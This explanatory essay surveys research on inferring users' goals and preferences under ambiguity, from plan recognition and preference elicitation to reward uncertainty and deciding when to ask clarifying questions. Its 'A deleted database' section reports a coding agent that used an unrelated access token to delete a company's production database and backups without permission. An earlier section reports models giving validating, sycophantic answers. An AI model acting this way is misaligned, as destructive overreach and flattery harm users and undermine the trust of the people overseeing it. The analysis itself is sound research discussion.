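Carberry's system accepts the best reading of a user's goal only if its plausibility is above a threshold and no rival's plausibility is within a set distance of it. A goal's plausibility is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it, so two rival goals can both score 1. In her examples, which come from a program that advises university students, the threshold is 0.9 and the required distance is 0.7.

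| Evidence about the student | Most plausible goal | Nearest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks about a probability course | math major, 1.00 | computer science major, 0.15 | infer a math major |
| is doing a math major | Bachelor of Arts, 1.00 | Bachelor of Science, 0.85 | wait |
| wants to take an electrical engineering course | electrical engineering major, 1.00 | computer science major, 0.85 | wait |
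| also asks about a computer science course | computer science major, 0.99 | electrical engineering major, 0.06 | infer a computer science major |

The last two rows concern one student, whose two questions together are enough to infer what he wants, although neither is enough alone. The program can also revise an inference. If it has inferred that this student wants a Bachelor of Science and he then asks about a foreign-language requirement that only the Bachelor of Arts has, it drops the Bachelor of Science, keeps the computer science major and infers a Bachelor of Arts.

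### When the obvious reading is wrong

Carberry's argument depends on the speaker and the listener finding the same reading obvious, but some people do go to the supermarket to cash a check. If a default is right for 95 percent of requests, the other 5 percent may come mostly from the same few people. One might be an archivist who always uses "clear out" to mean "transfer to storage", and whom the assistant misreads nearly every time. Carberry's program assigns some belief to an "other" category, which covers unusual plans and users' misconceptions, but it still accepts the usual goal when that belief is small.

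The user may also know less than the assistant supposes. Not mentioning an archive is evidence against reading C only if the user knows that the assistant can archive files. A user who believes that deleted files always go to a recycle bin has no reason to add a warning, and a user who has forgotten that the folder contains final reports has not made a decision about them by leaving them out of the message.

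Mistakes by an agent also do more harm than mistakes by Carberry's program, which only gave advice. If the program guesses the wrong degree, the student gets an odd answer and can correct it. If an agent deletes a file because of a wrong inference, it may not be able to restore the file. Agents also tend to build one inference on another. If three inferences each have a 90 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 percent of the time.

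### What language models assume about users

Language models learn largely from what people write to one another, so they may have learned which readings people find obvious in human conversation, but users may expect something different from a machine. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues investigated this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), using questions such as "did I do something wrong?", which can be a request for an honest assessment or for comfort. Models often answer that the user did nothing wrong.

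The researchers asked models to give three possible descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. Separately, the models scored users from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as how much the user was seeking validation or information. The prompts came from six collections. Three concerned personal dilemmas, including Reddit posts by people who were in the wrong in a dispute. The others covered trivia, false beliefs about cancer and ordinary chatbot conversations.

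In the personal collections, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28 percent of the outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 27 percent of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the ordinary conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

The models were not very good at ranking their own descriptions. For each of 90 sampled prompts, annotators chose the most accurate of three descriptions, which a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth. They chose the top-ranked one more than 40 percent of the time for every model, compared with 33 percent by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The test was hard because all the options were plausible, but an assistant has to make the same kind of choice when a request has several plausible readings, and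 acting on its top-ranked reading would often be a mistake.

To test whether the assumptions affect the answers, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate the assumption scores from the internal activity of two Llama models. They then shifted that activity in the direction associated with each assumption as the models wrote. Strengthening assumptions such as "this user wants emotional support" made the answers more validating and less direct, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less validating. However, strengthening "this user wants objectivity" unexpectedly made the answers more indirect, and the effects on factual errors were small. The researchers caution that the probes may be detecting features of the wording that correlate with an assumption.

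They also asked crowdworkers what kind of support people look for. One group judged what the asker was seeking from other people, and another imagined asking an AI system the same question.

| Questions | Chose comfort or reassurance when asking a person | Chose it when asking an AI | 
|---|---|---|
| 50 Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |
| 48 questions worded to hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |

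The models' average validation-seeking scores were over 0.72, which is closer to what people expect from one another. The instructions may explain some of the gap between the groups, since one group judged what someone else was seeking and the other said what they themselves would expect. What people expect from an AI may also differ from what they want.

More than half of the responses favored comfort or reassurance, even when the person was asking an AI. A model that always acts on the most likely reading could therefore keep offering comfort or reassurance, even if it had these figures, and would disappoint more than four people in ten. With a commitment threshold of 0.85, it would need more evidence before settling on either reading. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may make different assumptions.

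### Plausible enough to act on

Suppose a doctor gives one disease a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, and the treatment for each would harm a patient who has the other. The first disease is the best explanation, but the doctor has no good reason to act on it alone. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a logic that separates plausible hypotheses from those worth committing to.

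Each hypothesis has a score from 0 to 1. The scores measure how well a hypothesis explains the evidence, and they need not add up to 1. A hypothesis is plausible if its score reaches a low floor, ε. The reasoner may commit to it only if it meets two further conditions:

- Its score is at least τ, the commitment threshold.
- It leads every plausible rival by a margin, δ, that grows with τ and with how strongly the two hypotheses conflict.

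In Pareschi's worked example, the required margin δ is half of the threshold τ multiplied by the strength of the conflict, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the user mentions that the disk is full, so that reading B now scores 0.9 and reading A scores 0.5. The two readings conflict completely over the old finals, so the strength is 1. If τ is 0.85, B passes the threshold but leads by 0.4, which is less than the required margin of 0.425, so the assistant is not allowed to delete the old finals permanently. If τ is 0.5 for actions that the user can undo, the margin is 0.25, and the assistant may move them to a recoverable trash folder.

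Carberry's program already had a threshold and a margin, and she set both by how critical the domain was, with medicine stricter than travel. Pareschi adds a margin that varies from one rival to another. This is meant to stop a reasoner from committing to a hypothesis that crossed the threshold slightly ahead of an incompatible one, when a small error in the scores could have reversed their order.

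The scores are harder to defend. Pareschi gives "A or B" the higher of the two scores. With the original figures for the folder, this is 0.6, whereas the probability that the user means A or B is 0.9. Both readings involve deleting the drafts, so a threshold of 0.85 would allow the deletion if applied to the probability, but not if applied to Pareschi's score. An assistant should add up the probabilities of all the readings that support an action and compare the total with its threshold.

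Combining hypotheses causes the opposite problem. In Pareschi's example of an epidemic, the hypothesis that transport hubs drive the spread scores 0.66 and the hypothesis that workplaces drive it scores 0.61. Their compatibility is 0.6, so the combined hypothesis scores 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.66 × 0.61, or about 0.90. It passes the threshold of 0.85 although neither part does. The probability that two claims are both true can never exceed the probability of the less likely one. Pareschi accepts this and intends the scores to differ from probabilities, because a combined account can explain more than its parts. But someone about to delete files needs to know how likely the reading is to be right, so a designer would do better to keep the threshold and the margin and apply them to probabilities.

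A Bayesian might object that none of this requires a new logic. Suppose an office is about to shred the only paper copy of a record, and the scanned copy has a 0.97 probability of being readable. If losing the record would be 1,000 times as bad as waiting for someone to check the scan, the expected harm from shredding now is 30 times the harm from waiting. Standard decision theory already recommends waiting, even though the scan is probably readable.

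Pareschi agrees that this is technically correct but makes two replies. First, in the Bayesian account, inference ends with the figure of 0.97, and a separate theory of decisions determines whether to act. In his logic, the inference itself can conclude that an explanation is "plausible, but not yet worth committing to". Second, calculating expected loss requires probabilities and loss values that people may not have, especially in a crisis with no past cases to learn from.

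Building the threshold into the logic is useful because an auditor can see what the threshold was and whether the system respected it. The appeal to missing numbers is less convincing. Pareschi acknowledges that his logic contains no actions, losses or measures of reversibility, and that someone outside it has to choose τ and the margin. Whoever sets τ at 0.85 has still judged how bad a mistake would be compared with a delay, but hasn't written that judgment down. The logic is most useful to a designer who has already worked out the stakes and wants a system that applies the result consistently.

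### A deleted database

A threshold does little good if the agent is confident and wrong. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, along with its backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who wrote on X that the deletion took about nine seconds, as Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) reported.

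The agent was doing routine development work when it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026), it used an access token from an unrelated file. The agent acted as though its task included permission to delete the volume and the volume held nothing that mattered. The second assumption was more about the facts than the user's wishes, and the agent could have checked it.

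The agent's reasons are less certain than its actions. Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) advises caution because some details come from the chatbot's own explanation of what it did. It also says the company eventually recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours.

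TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface let one call erase a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens had broad permissions. A confidence threshold inside the agent would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had been unsure. A confirmation step at Railway would have stopped the call until somebody approved it, however confident the agent was.

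## Inferring preferences when several sets of preferences fit

Users don't want to confirm every small choice an assistant makes, such as whether to check a set of figures quickly or thoroughly, so the assistant has to infer their preferences from what they have said or done before. Usually several sets of preferences fit that evidence, just as several readings fit one message, so the skeptical and credulous rules apply here too. A preference is necessary if it holds in every set that fits the evidence, and possible if it holds in at least one.

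### Preferences the user never stated

The terms "necessarily preferred" and "possibly preferred" come from robust ordinal regression, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) credits the approach to 2008 work by Greco and colleagues. A value function gives each option a number, and it is compatible if it reproduces the comparisons the user has already made. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines option a as necessarily preferred to option b if a is at least as good as b under all compatible value functions, and as possibly preferred if this holds under at least one.

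Suppose an assistant can check the figures in a report in three ways, each scored on speed and on thoroughness. Speed has a weight w between 0 and 1, and thoroughness has a weight of 1 − w.

| Method | Speed | Thoroughness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 7 | 7 − 5w |

The user says they prefer X to Z, so 2 + 6w is greater than 7 − 5w, which means w is greater than 5/11, or about 0.45. Y beats Z whenever w is greater than 0.4, which is true of every remaining weight. The preference for Y over Z is therefore necessary, although the user has never mentioned Y. X beats Y only if w is greater than 0.5. Weights of 0.7 and 0.48 both fit what the user said, but the first favors X and the second favors Y, so each preference is possible and neither is necessary.

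A program can test whether a preference follows from the evidence by adding the opposite preference and checking for a contradiction. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, prove that this test is correct for their own kind of preference model, and it also works here. Adding "Z is better than Y" would require w to be both below 0.4 and above 5/11, which is impossible, so the preference for Y over Z follows. Adding "Y is better than X" still allows weights between 5/11 and 0.5, so the preference for X over Y does not follow.

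As with stable extensions, the program should first check that at least one weight fits. If the user later says that they prefer Z to Y, no weight fits, so every preference would count as necessary.

Many learning systems look for the one set of preferences that fits best. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) contrasts this with reasoning over all the sets that fit. A system that settled on a weight of 0.7 would treat the preference for X over Y as just as well established as the preference for Y over Z. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) describes relying on necessary preferences as a conservative approach when the user's statements do not determine a single function.

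How conservative it is depends on which value functions the designer admits in the first place. The user's one statement, that they prefer X to Z, supports different conclusions under different assumptions:

| Assumption about the user | Y over Z | X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| values each criterion separately, and never values a higher score less | open | open |
| uses a weighted sum of the scores | necessary | open |
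| puts one criterion first and uses the other only to break ties | necessary | necessary |

Under the weakest assumption, the user might consider any speed below 8 too slow and any thoroughness below 7 useless. Such a user could prefer X to Z and still like Y least. Under the strongest assumption, preferring X to Z shows that speed comes first, which settles the whole ranking. Wilson and colleagues describe the same trade-off and note that less cautious inference can be valuable, for example when a recommender system must decide what to show next. But the extra conclusions come from the assumption, so they are wrong if the user doesn't think that way.

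In their own models, the user ranks criteria by importance and compares options on the most important one first. Several criteria may be equally important, in which case the user combines their costs. One example has three options with these costs:

| Option | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| β | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| γ | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the user says that α is at least as good as β, it follows that α is at least as good as γ, but nothing follows about how β compares with γ. If the user says that α is strictly better than β, it also follows that γ is better than β, because only cost 1, alone or added to cost 3, can make α better than β, and γ is better than β on both measures. An assistant that records "at least as good" as "better" can therefore draw conclusions that the user's statement doesn't support. If the designer also assumes that no two criteria are equally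 important, α must be strictly better than γ. This assumption also makes the inference problem easier to compute, since it is then in P instead of coNP-complete.

### Choosing between X and Y

The assistant now knows that Z is worse than Y, but it still has to choose between X and Y. It can't make that choice using the skeptical rule, so it needs a decision rule.

One such rule is minimax regret. The regret of an option is how much less value it has than the best option under the user's actual preferences. The assistant doesn't know those preferences, so it finds the largest regret each option could have and picks the option with the smallest. Another rule, maximin, picks the option whose lowest possible value is highest.

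| Method | Lowest value | Worst regret | Where the worst regret occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | about 4.73 | about 0.27 | w just above 5/11, where Y is best |
| Y | 5 | 3 | w = 1, where X is best |
| Z | 2 | 6 | w = 1, where X is best |

Minimax regret picks X, because no other method can beat it by more than about 0.27. Maximin picks Y, because Y is worth 5 whatever the weight. Maximin ignores how much better the user could have done, so it gives up a possible gain of 3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.27.

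Both rules go beyond what the skeptical rule supports. The assistant picks X because X can't be much worse than Y, but the user may still prefer Y. The assistant therefore should not record "the user prefers X to Y" and reason from that later. Asking whether speed matters at least as much as thoroughness would settle the choice, but would improve it by at most 0.27. Whether that justifies interrupting the user depends on the question's expected value.

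### Working back from a choice

An assistant often sees what a user chose without being told why. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) studies how to work backwards from the conclusions someone reached to the preferences that could have produced them. This inference is a form of abduction, with the choice as the observation and the possible preferences as its explanations.

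Their arguments rest on assumptions. One set of assumptions attacks another by implying the contrary of an assumption in that other set. Preferences can reverse an attack. If the attacking set contains an assumption that ranks below its target, the target attacks that set instead.

In their example, a travel website offers Alice a journey by ground or by air. The framework's assumptions are "train", "plane" and "air-conditioned vehicle". Train and air conditioning together attack plane, and plane and air conditioning together attack train. Without preferences, the framework has two preferred extensions, one with the train and one with the plane. Alice chooses to travel by ground.

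The algorithm goes through the attacks one by one, lists the preferences under which her choice survives each, and combines them. It finds six sets of preferences:

| Set | Train and plane | Train and air conditioning | Plane and air conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | train higher | equal | air conditioning higher |
| 2 | train higher | equal | equal |
| 3 | equal | train higher | air conditioning higher |
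| 4 | equal | train higher | equal |
| 5 | train higher | train higher | air conditioning higher |
| 6 | train higher | train higher | equal |

The framework requires a transitive ranking, which excludes sets 2, 3 and 4. In set 2, for instance, the plane ranks equal to air conditioning and air conditioning ranks equal to the train, yet the train ranks above the plane. Alice ranks the train above the plane in all three remaining sets, so that preference is necessary under the skeptical rule, even though no preference in the table appears in all six sets.

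Mahesar and colleagues instead filter the sets with a credulous test. They call a preference unique to a choice if it appears in at least one set for that choice and in no set for any other choice. "Train above air conditioning" passes, even though the two rank equally in set 1. An assistant could use the unique preferences to decide what to ask Alice about, but it should not assume she holds all of them.

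Mahesar and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every set of the kinds they define and no others. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the framework. If Alice took the train because it was cheaper, none of the six sets contains her reason, since price is not among the assumptions.

### Rewards that nobody can state exactly

Choosing a method or a journey is a single decision, but many tasks take a series of steps. Researchers usually model these as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state with a certain probability. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

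Most people can't supply the numbers. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it very hard to express the strength of their preferences precisely, and that a reward function needs a figure for every action in every state. They therefore assume only that the true reward function r belongs to a feasible set 𝓡, which might consist of upper and lower limits for each figure. If V(π, r) is the value of policy π under r, they choose the policy π that minimizes

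max over r in 𝓡 of [max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)]

The expression in square brackets is the regret of π if r is the true reward function, and the outer maximum is the largest such regret over all feasible r. If this maximum is δ, no other policy can beat π by more than δ under any feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier mention that Leonard Savage, who first suggested the criterion, did not endorse it. They prefer it to maximin, which they found led to conservative policies.

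Their system then asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?" Each answer halves the range of possible values for one reward. The system asks about rewards with wide ranges in situations that are expected to come up often under its current policy or the policy that would beat it by the most.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. The system needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. By the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68 percent of their original total width. A simpler strategy, which always asked about the widest range, cut the total width to 16 percent but reduced regret more slowly. An assistant can therefore find the best policy while much of the detail of the user's preferences is still uncertain.

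A larger test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of those combinations. When maximin guided the same questioning strategy, the questions covered 68 percent. Calculating minimax regret exactly was practical only for small problems, but an approximation kept the average error well under 10 percent.

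### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Even when a designer writes down a complete reward function, it may be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the supplied function, which it calls a proxy reward, as evidence of what the designer wants.

In their example, Alice, here a robot engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. If it maximizes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

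The proposed inference starts from the assumption that designers tend to choose proxies that work well where they tested them. If w* is the true reward and w̃ is the proxy, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the expected true value of the behavior that w̃ produces in the training environment)

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely given the proxy. The training maps contained no lava, so a reward function that heavily penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignores it. Unless the robot has other information, the proxy gives it no reason to favor either.

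To handle this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample a set of likely reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Suppose a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. The robot counts it as −10 and goes around it. If the robot used the average, which is zero, it would drive through.

Worst-case planning requires a reference point, because only differences between rewards matter. If the designer sets the value of the starting position to zero under every sampled reward function, the robot leaves it only for a route that is better than staying put under all of them. With that reference point, worst-case planning is the skeptical rule. In the experiments, the reference point that worked best was instead the average experience the robot would have had in training. The researchers suspect this was because the test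 maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route.

Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped. One sampled reward function that penalizes lava is then enough to keep the robot off it. If the robot instead picks a single worst function for the entire route, that function has to capture the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

On test maps with 5 percent lava, robots that used this inference entered the lava in fewer runs than robots that took the proxy literally. This was also true when the robots had no lava sensor and had to work from raw observations. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

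The main drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important for solving this. The method also fails if no reward function under consideration is close to the true one. Later researchers applied the worst-case idea in different ways. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes versions that apply it to each state or to the whole route. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues apply it to what an agent leaves behind for others, scoring the final state by whichever possible value function rates it lowest.

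### Asking about side effects

A robot can also apply caution separately to each thing it might change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the robot's surroundings into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. This is the skeptical rule, because the robot makes a change only if every set of preferences that fits its instructions would allow it.

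In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. It could cross a carpet and dirty it, move one of two boxes whose contents may be fragile, or walk around the boxes. Every route except the one over the carpet involves opening a door. Suppose there is also a long route that changes nothing the robot is unsure about, and that the times are as follows:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Time |
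|---|---|---|
| over the carpet | carpet | 10 seconds |
| past box 1 | box 1, door | 14 seconds |
| past box 2 | box 2, door | 15 seconds |
| around the boxes | door | 20 seconds |
| the long way | none | 40 seconds |

If the robot doesn't ask, it must take the long way. The building also contains a third box and another closed door, but the robot has no reason to ask about them because no best route would disturb them. To list the features that matter, the algorithm first plans as if the user allowed every change, which gives the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds box 1 and the door to the list, and repeats this process until the list stops growing. Four features matter here, and they can be locked in 16 combinations. The algorithm skips 11 of these because it has already found the best route for them.

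Now suppose the robot may interrupt the user once to ask about two features. For each pair of features, it calculates how much time it could lose by asking about that pair instead of another.

- If it asks about the carpet and the door, the worst case is that the user protects the carpet but would have allowed it to move box 1 and open the door. It takes 20 seconds when it could have taken 14, so its regret is 6.
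- If it asks about the carpet and box 1, it could learn that it may move the box but not that it may open the door, and would then have to go the long way. Its regret is 26.
- If it asks about box 1 and the door, the user might protect both but not mind a dirty carpet. Its regret is 30.

Every other pair has a regret of at least 26, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door. Zhang and colleagues used minimax regret to choose the question, but the robot still acts by the skeptical rule. As long as the user answers correctly, a badly chosen question therefore wastes time but never leads the robot to damage something the user wanted to protect.

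This version assumes that the robot knows at least one safe route from the start. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers consider a robot that doesn't. It asks about features until it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask about as few as possible.

### When the set is too rich

All of these methods work because something limits the set of possible preferences. In the X, Y, Z example, for instance, extra speed is good under all the possible weights. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows what happens without such limits.

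He measures proportional regret, which is the share of the attainable value that a policy loses:

(best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value)

Proportional regret is 0 for a best policy and 1 for a worst one. Suppose the set contains both a reward function R and its reverse, which gives a low reward to everything that R gives a high reward. The best policy under one is the worst under the other, and a policy with a proportional regret of p under R has a proportional regret of 1 − p under the reverse. At least one of these numbers is 0.5 or more, so no policy can guarantee losing less than half of the attainable value. Turner calls this a no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to any set that includes every way of assigning rewards within some range, as long as the agent has a meaningful choice to make.

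An assistant might not know whether the user wants all 40 drafts deleted or all 40 kept. If each draft matters equally, deleting 20 loses half the value either way, and no other plan has a better worst case. The assistant can improve on that only if it has evidence about the user.

Turner uses proportional regret because ordinary regret depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the regret ten times larger, although the preferences are the same. But switching to proportional regret can reverse a decision. In the X, Y, Z example, Y's worst proportional regret is 0.5, while X's approaches 1, so the assistant would now choose Y. When w is just above 5/11, all three methods are worth between 4.7 and 5. X is close to the bottom of that range, so choosing it loses nearly all of the small difference between the best and worst methods. Minimizing proportional regret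 treats that loss as worse than losing half of a much larger difference. A designer who knows that the scores mean the same thing for every user should probably keep ordinary regret, since it reflects how much is at stake.

The theorem concerns an agent that never learns more about what to optimize, but Turner also considers one that a supervisor can correct after t steps. If the agent can always return to its starting state within k further steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, that is just under 10 percent. In one of his examples, the agent must start by choosing irreversibly between two outcomes, and the set contains users who prefer each. The worst case is then a total loss, however soon the correction comes. Turner acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume that the supervisor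 can switch the agent to any policy.

### Wishes that seemed too obvious to mention

One way to narrow the set is to consider what the user believes about the task. People leave out wishes that they think will come true anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist wants to see the city center on the way but doesn't mention it, because they don't know about the metro and believe every route goes through the center. An agent that chooses the metro gets them to the museum, but they miss the center.

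Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every successful route to the goal passes through it. An implicit subgoal is a state that the user wants to pass through and regards as a bottleneck. The agent knows how the world works but not what the user believes about it, so it starts with a set of possible user models. Each describes one way the user might think the world works. The method has five steps:

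1. For each user model, find the bottlenecks. To test a state, the program attaches a penalty to it that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, there is a way around the state, so it is not a bottleneck.
2. Combine the bottlenecks from all the models into one list of candidate subgoals.
3. Check whether one policy can reach the goal and pass through every candidate in the real world. If so, follow it without asking anything.
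4. If not, drop candidates one at a time to find the largest combinations that a single policy can achieve.
5. Ask the user whether particular candidates matter, until some policy covers every candidate that could still matter or it becomes clear that no policy can cover those the user wants.

The set of user models may be infinite, but the first step needs only finitely many of them. Whether a state is a bottleneck depends on which outcomes of an action are possible, not on how likely they are. The program can therefore replace each action whose outcome is uncertain with several actions, one for each possible outcome, and only finitely many models of that kind exist.

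The third step applies the skeptical rule to plans, which differs from applying it to beliefs about the user. If only some models make the city center a bottleneck, a skeptical reasoner can't conclude that the tourist wants to see it. But a route that skips the center would disappoint the tourist under some models. To be acceptable under every model, a plan has to include every subgoal that appears in any of them, so the agent has to do more when it is unsure what the tourist wants.

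Suppose the candidates are a bridge, the city center and the port. The bridge is closed, and one-way streets prevent the agent from visiting both the center and the port. The agent first asks whether the bridge matters. If it does, no plan can satisfy the tourist, and the agent can stop asking. If it doesn't, the agent asks about the center. If the center doesn't matter either, the agent goes by the port without asking about it. If the center does matter, the agent also has to ask about the port.

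Tulli and colleagues prove that the agent does best to ask first about the candidates it can't reach at all. Until those questions are answered, it can't confirm that any plan is good enough, so asking something else first never reduces the number of questions. For the remaining candidates, the program treats questioning as a separate planning problem, with a large penalty for each question. Among plans that need equally few questions, it favors those that reach the goal sooner.

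They tested the method on simulated grids with 20 possible user models per problem and compared it with asking about every bottleneck. The table shows the average number of questions, with the figure for their method first.

| Environment | 4×4 grid | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddles | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | about 3.2 / 11.6 |
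| Rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | about 3.2 / 11.6 |

On the largest grids, the method avoided more than 70 percent of the questions in three of the environments and none in Four Rooms. Each configuration ran only three times, and the paper's p-values for the 6×6 grids are all above 0.05, so the smaller reductions are uncertain. The search for achievable combinations also becomes slow, taking more than five minutes on a grid of just 64 squares.

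In the user study, 54 people compared two robots. Twenty-eight imagined wanting to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, because they believed they had to take a ferry. The other 26 wanted coffee and expected dark roast, because they believed the robot could reach only the shelf where those beans were. One robot asked about every possible location or action, which meant 22 questions for the tour and five for the coffee. The other asked one question about a bottleneck the algorithm had identified. Participants watched both robots ask their questions and carry out the task, then said which they would buy.

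Thirty-seven participants, or 68.5 percent, preferred the robot that asked one question to the robot that asked about everything, a majority unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009). The preference was clearer for the tour (20 of 28) than for the coffee (17 of 26), where it was not statistically significant by itself. The study shows that most people would rather answer one question than many, but not that the algorithm picked the right question, because no robot asked a single question chosen some other way.

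The method relies on the user's real beliefs being included in the set of user models, and it can find only wishes that the user thinks will inevitably be fulfilled. A tourist who would enjoy passing a particular café, but knows that many routes miss it, has to tell the agent about that wish. The agent may also take a detour to satisfy a wish the user doesn't have, since a tourist who expects to cross a river doesn't necessarily care about crossing it.

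The method also assumes that users always answer its questions correctly. In the study, only 68.1 percent of participants' answers matched what the best plan required, and on the question about loading the coffee beans, almost no one's did. Tulli and colleagues take this as evidence that people understand a task differently from the robot, which is the problem they set out to solve. But if some of those answers were mistakes, the agent would drop subgoals that the user wanted, and the method would not detect the error.

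## Deciding whether to ask the user, and what to ask

Asking the user can settle what inference leaves open, but it takes the user's time. An assistant therefore has to judge whether a question is worth asking and, if so, which one.

### Asking only if the answer would change the reply

Many early advice-giving programs tried to identify the one plan a user was pursuing before they answered. Van Beek and Cohen, in *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Cooperative Response Generation* (1991), argued that this is often unnecessary. The program needs to know only whether the possible plans call for different replies. Their procedure uses the kind of plan library that Kautz designed:

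1. List every plan that fits what the user has said.
2. Critique each plan by giving it one of four labels: a precondition fails, the timing is inconsistent, a better plan exists, or the plan has no fault. The label names the precondition or the better plan.
3. If every plan has the same label, answer without asking anything. If the plans share a fault, mention it in the answer.
4. Otherwise, group the plans by label. Starting at the top of the library, find the group that takes the fewest events to describe.
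5. Ask whether the user is pursuing one of those events. If so, keep only that group, and if not, drop it.
6. Stop as soon as the remaining plans have the same label. Until then, repeat from step 4 one level further down.

Suppose a student asks, "Can I drop numerical analysis?" The program finds three possible plans:

| Reason for dropping the course | Critique |
|---|---|
| to avoid failing it | will not work, because the student is already failing |
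| to avoid an uninteresting professor | switching to another section is better |
| to resolve a scheduling conflict | switching to another section is better |

The critiques differ, so the program asks, "Are you trying to avoid failing the course?" If the student says yes, it warns that they can drop the course but will still fail, because their mark will be recorded as a withdrawal while failing. If the student says no, two plans remain with the same critique, so the program doesn't ask whether the problem is the professor or the timetable. It replies that the student can drop the course but would do better to switch sections.

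In another example, a cook who is making marinara sauce asks an expert whether red wine is a good choice. The dish could be fettuccine, spaghetti or chicken. Red wine suits all three, so the expert can say yes without asking which it is. If the expert also knows that the dinner guest is a vegetarian, only the chicken plan has a fault. The expert then asks, "Are you making a meat dish?", and either answer shows whether the cook's plan has that fault. Van Beek and Cohen point out that the more open question "What are you making?" could get the reply "dinner".

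A skeptical assistant therefore needs to ask less than the word "skeptical" suggests. KnowNo, the robot system that asked for help whenever two options remained, would have asked the cook to name the dish. In the folder example, the assistant can move the 40 drafts to a holding area without asking, and reading C is the only one it has to rule out before deleting them.

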